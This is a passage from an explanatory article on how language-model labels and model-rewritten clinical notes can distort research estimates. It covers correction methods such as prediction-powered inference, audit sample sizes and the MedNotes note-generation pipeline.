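| Misses 3% of events on the new drug and 30% on the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate labellers produced larger errors than the least accurate one. One made the new drug look much safer than it was, and the other made it look more dangerous.

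Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies with labels from eight language models. The first was a trial of a reading program for schoolchildren, in which people had scored the children's essays. The scores from all eight models showed that the program helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The closest estimate came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, although the highest correlation among the models was 0.73.

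The second study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention the country's officials in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models led to the opposite conclusion. This result is weaker evidence against relying on high agreement, because agreement was low. Any two sets of labels, including the original human ones, differed on 29% to 66% of the news items.

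In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from published research. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. Judged against the results from human labels, labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses.

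The 31% partly reflects how Baumann and colleagues counted errors. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the human labels gave a statistically significant result and the model's labels didn't, or the other way round, so a tiny change near the significance threshold could count as an error. Reversed effects, which are harder to attribute to such small changes, occurred in 4% to 16% of cases. The best model they tested was GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better.

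More recent models still have the problem. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had three language models and several older tools guess the race of nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters from their names. The voters had stated their own race when they registered. Black voters are much more likely than White voters to register as Democrats, but every tool's guesses understated this gap, by 36% to 65%.

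One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled only about half the voters. 89% of those labels were correct, but the voters it left out were disproportionately older and Black, so its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. Transformed data can be skewed in the same way if a developer discards records that the model can't rewrite well and then reports agreement on the rest.

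Errors don't always concentrate in one group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared model labels with those of human annotators from different demographic groups in three datasets. None of its 21 tests found a significant difference in error rates between groups after correction for the number of tests. But a comparison between groups can be wrong even when their error rates are equal, for example if a rewriter hides 5% of reactions at one practice and invents the same number at another.

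A change of model can also be mistaken for a change in the world. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) points out that models err in different directions, so researchers who switch models midway may reverse their own findings. A hospital that replaced its anonymizer in June could likewise see recorded drug reactions fall that month, although nothing had changed for its patients.

### Correcting an estimate with checked labels

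Researchers can remove this kind of bias by checking a small random sample. Suppose reviewers compare 100 rewritten notes from each practice with the originals. At Practice A they find 9 notes that lost a reaction, and at Practice B they find no changes. Write $\hat Y_i$ for the label on a rewritten note and $Y_i$ for the correct label. With $n$ notes in total and $m$ checked ones, the corrected rate for a practice is

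$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\left(Y_i - \hat Y_i\right)$$

For Practice A this gives 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.20, and for Practice B it gives 0.15 + 0 = 0.15, which are the true rates.

This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that it gives valid results even if the model's labels are poor. Good labels make the estimate more precise, because the sample then has to account only for the model's errors. In the example, the corrected difference between the practices has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 5.4 points if the researchers used only the checked notes.

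A sample of 100 notes per practice is still too small to show that Practice A has more reactions, because the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. With 300 per practice, it would run from about 1.6 to 8.4. Researchers can calculate the sample size they need in advance, but *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that it will be too small if they treat the model's labels as correct.

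The sample has to be random. If reviewers check only the notes whose originals are easy to find, the errors in those notes may not be typical. The model also must not have been trained on the checked notes. In an example with house prices, Song and colleagues show that using the same data for training and checking makes the intervals too narrow.

*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, allows reviewers to check some records more often than others. Each record needs a known, nonzero chance $\pi_i$ of being checked. The researchers then replace each label with

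$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat g_i\right)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the correct label based on the model's label and other information, and $R_i$ is 1 if reviewers checked the record and 0 if they didn't. If reviewers check one note in five at Practice A and one in twenty at Practice B, an error at Practice A counts 5 times and an error at Practice B counts 20 times. This lets them concentrate on a group in which they expect trouble without distorting the result. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

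Two large tests gave different results on how much model labels add once researchers have checked a sample. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, used 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. Using those 250 labels to correct the estimates removed the bias for all the models and prompts they tried, and the corrected estimates were more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

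Baumann and colleagues had less success with corrections, which prevented false discoveries but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected labels did. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions overall, at about 20%. The results may differ partly because sorting bills by topic is easier than many of their 37 tasks. When a model's labels are poor, subtracting their errors adds noise. Researchers can limit this noise by giving the model's labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

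*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a correction that needs no checked labels. It combines three or more models and assumes that their errors are unrelated once researchers account for the correct label and for features of the text, such as its difficulty. This assumption may be reasonable for models that label original texts, although Ludwig and colleagues doubt it because models share much of their training data. It is much harder to defend for rewritten notes, because if the rewriter has deleted the reaction, every model that reads the new note will probably miss it.

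The hospital therefore has to check its sample while it still has the sources. It could then publish each practice's error rates with the notes, so outside researchers can correct their estimates too.

### Reading records and keeping them for later

Correcting an average doesn't change the individual notes, so a doctor who opens one of Practice A's 90 damaged notes still finds no reaction recorded. Someone who relies on individual records needs either the source or a direct measurement of how often the relevant facts are wrong. For the warfarin note, that measurement is the share of notes with a wrong dose or decision. How large a share is acceptable depends on what the reader will do with the notes. A student using them to learn medical abbreviations can tolerate many more errors than a doctor about to write a prescription.

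Records kept for unknown uses need the widest check, because nobody can choose the right task in advance. The simplest safeguard is to keep the sources under restricted access. If the hospital must delete the sources, it can first measure semantic fidelity on a random sample and store the results with the data. If privacy rules allow, it can also use a program to copy commonly needed details, such as doses and dates, directly from the sources into a separate table.

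### Conditions for relying on a metric beyond its task

Hospitals will sometimes want to use label agreement as evidence about more than the label, for example when reviewers can't read enough notes. The failures of surrogates in medicine and the experiments on rewritten data suggest five conditions for doing so.

A task metric doesn't measure most of the content, so it is safest to use a transformation that can't alter the unmeasured part. If a program replaces the names in a note and copies everything else, the dose can change only if the program mistakes it for a name. Developers can confirm this by comparing the original and the output outside the replaced passages. A model that rewrites the whole note could change the dose even if its instructions tell it to change only the names.

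There should also be evidence from several transformations of the same kind that better agreement goes with better fidelity. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, warn that a validated surrogate can be trusted only for the drugs or class of drugs tested. For example, what doctors knew about tumor shrinkage under chemotherapy didn't carry over to checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer. Across 24 trials of those drugs, the correlation between effects on tumor shrinkage and on survival was only 0.57. Similarly, a hospital can infer little about an anonymizer that rewrites sentences from results for ten that mask words.

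A task metric is not enough if developers tuned the transformation on it, because a relation between the metric and semantic corruption found among untuned transformations may not hold after tuning. Developers who have already tuned on label agreement need a different measurement to judge the result.

Whoever releases the data should state what the test covered. For the practice's notes, the statement might read: "We tested this data for counting drug reactions in adults' notes from 2025. We did not check doses, dates or treatment decisions." Otherwise, a researcher who sees only "agreement 0.99" may assume it covers the doses. The statement should also name the model version, because an update can change how the model rewrites notes.

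Finally, reviewers should regularly audit random records, including records that kept their labels. The notes, the model or the users may change after the tests, so the other four conditions may no longer hold. A monthly sample of 60 notes is enough to catch a sudden deterioration. If the share of notes with serious errors rises to 5%, the next sample has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, of including at least one such note.

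Some of these conditions matter more than others. If developers have confirmed that a program changed only names, they hardly need evidence from other transformations. Audits are the hardest to omit because only they measure the fidelity of the records people are using.

### How many records to audit

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a share $p$ of records contains a serious error, the chance that a random sample of $n$ records contains none of them is

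$$(1-p)^n$$

If the error rate is 1%, the probability that a random sample of 300 records contains no errors is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. An audit that finds no errors in such a sample therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

Drug safety researchers use the same calculation for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. They call it the *rule of three*, because the upper limit is about $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that seeing no cases doesn't mean the drug carries no risk.

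| Records checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 error | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically 0 | 5% |

About three times out of four, a sample of 300 records would miss an error that affects one record in 1,000. In a collection of a million notes, that error would affect 1,000 patients. A sample needs about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of catching it.

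Errors in the sample raise the upper limit to about 1.6% if reviewers find one serious error in 300 notes, and to about 2.6% if they find three.

The limits in the table also hold only if reviewers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch only 80% of wrong doses, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of about 1.25% instead of 1%. The hospital can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting known errors among the notes.

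The error rate is less certain for parts of the collection. If only 60 of the 300 notes come from Practice A, finding no errors in those 60 is compatible with an error rate of up to 5% across that practice's notes. A hospital that expects users to compare practices should therefore sample each one separately.

Reviewing 300 notes at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and reviewing 3,000 takes 250. For rare but dangerous errors, it may take less time to have a program compare one kind of fact in every record, such as all the drug doses, and have reviewers check everything else.

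### MedNotes

MedNotes, a system that turns coded hospital data into readable clinical notes, combines direct fidelity checks with task tests. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues built it at Optum AI, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, and describe it in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026). For each visit, GPT-4.1 writes a note from a list of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results, and other model-based checkers compare the note with the list.

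The system accepts a note only if it meets four requirements:

| Check | Required | Average over all final notes |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | At least 0.95 | 0.980 |
| Important items from the source included | At least 90% | 99.1% |
| Consistency between sections | At least 0.67 | 0.761 |
| Critical invented claims per note | 0 | 0.028 |

If a note fails, the writing model receives a list of the note's faults and tries again, up to three rounds in total. Of 1,485 visits by 100 patients, 69.4% had an acceptable note after the first round and 91.4% after the third. The system discarded the other 128.

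The figure of 0.028 critical invented claims per note, or about 42 claims over 1,485 visits, doesn't show how many critical errors the checkers missed in the accepted notes. The system accepts a note only if the checkers found no such claims in it, so all 42 must be in the discarded notes.

Each retry gives the checkers another chance to overlook an error. Suppose a source record is so unclear that every note written from it contains a critical error, and the checkers overlook such an error 5% of the time. Over three rounds, the chance that they accept one of the notes is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Retrying until a note passes is a mild form of tuning on the metric, even though the metric here measures fidelity. An independent audit would show how often the checkers accept a flawed note, but a single physician reviewed only a small number of the notes, and Fatehi and colleagues call that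 review exploratory. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of accepted notes contain a serious error, reviewers would have to read about 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no serious errors.

Fatehi and colleagues also ran two train-on-transformed tests, in which they added the accepted notes to 100 real ones. In the first, a model predicted procedure billing codes from real hospital notes. Its F1 score, pooled over all codes, roughly doubled from 0.048 to 0.098 but was still very low. In the second, a model sorted paragraphs into four standard sections, and its accuracy rose from 78.5% to 97.2%.

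Neither task would have revealed a wrong dose. If a note prescribed 5 mg of warfarin instead of 3 mg, the paragraph would still belong to the same section and the procedure codes would be the same. The fidelity checks could catch that error because they compare the note with the patient's list of drugs, but they couldn't have shown that the notes are useful training data. The study doesn't include a model trained on unchecked notes, so it doesn't show whether checking the facts improved the task scores.

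Discarding the 128 notes could bias any rates estimated from the accepted ones. Fatehi and colleagues say that some records remain too sparse or ambiguous to produce a good note. If patients with sparse records are healthier or visit less often, the accepted notes will overstate how ill the hospital's patients are.

### When full fidelity is too much to ask

Developers can reasonably reply that full fidelity is expensive, sometimes conflicts with privacy and is often unnecessary.

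In MedNotes, writing a note cost about 2 cents and checking it cost about 7.6 cents. At that rate, checking a million notes would cost about $76,000, which is a serious objection to checking every note. Cost is a much weaker objection to auditing a sample, since the same checks on 300 notes would cost about $23. Reviewers' time costs more, but 25 hours of it is a small expense for a hospital that plans to share a million notes.

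The conflict with privacy is harder to resolve, because people can often identify someone from details other than a name. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 interviews whose speakers an AI agent with web search had already identified. After Microsoft's Presidio replaced names and similar details, three such agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers. With AURA, the method the paper proposes, they identified between 0 and 7.

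AURA also changes details about a person's work, background and habits that could identify them through a web search. This protects the speakers but removes information that researchers might want. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information that Li and colleagues had judged useful for analysis. A rewrite that kept all of it would probably have left many speakers identifiable.

Privacy is therefore a good reason to remove facts or make them vaguer, such as by writing "a hospital in the north" instead of the hospital's name. It is a weaker reason to replace them with false ones, which could end up in a researcher's table. The advantage of realistic fakes is that a stranger can't tell which details are real. Developers who use them for that reason can still tell users which kinds of detail are fake. AURA rewrites only the passages it has marked as risky, so a reviewer can concentrate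 on those.

A company that runs one classifier on the transformed records and then deletes them does not need full fidelity, and neither do many training sets. This may not be safe to assume if the records are kept for other uses, because the next user may need facts that the first one ignored. Even then, not every fact needs the same care. A hospital that shares notes for research on blood thinners could check every dose, every bleed and every decision to stop a drug, and leave the wording of the rest to the model.
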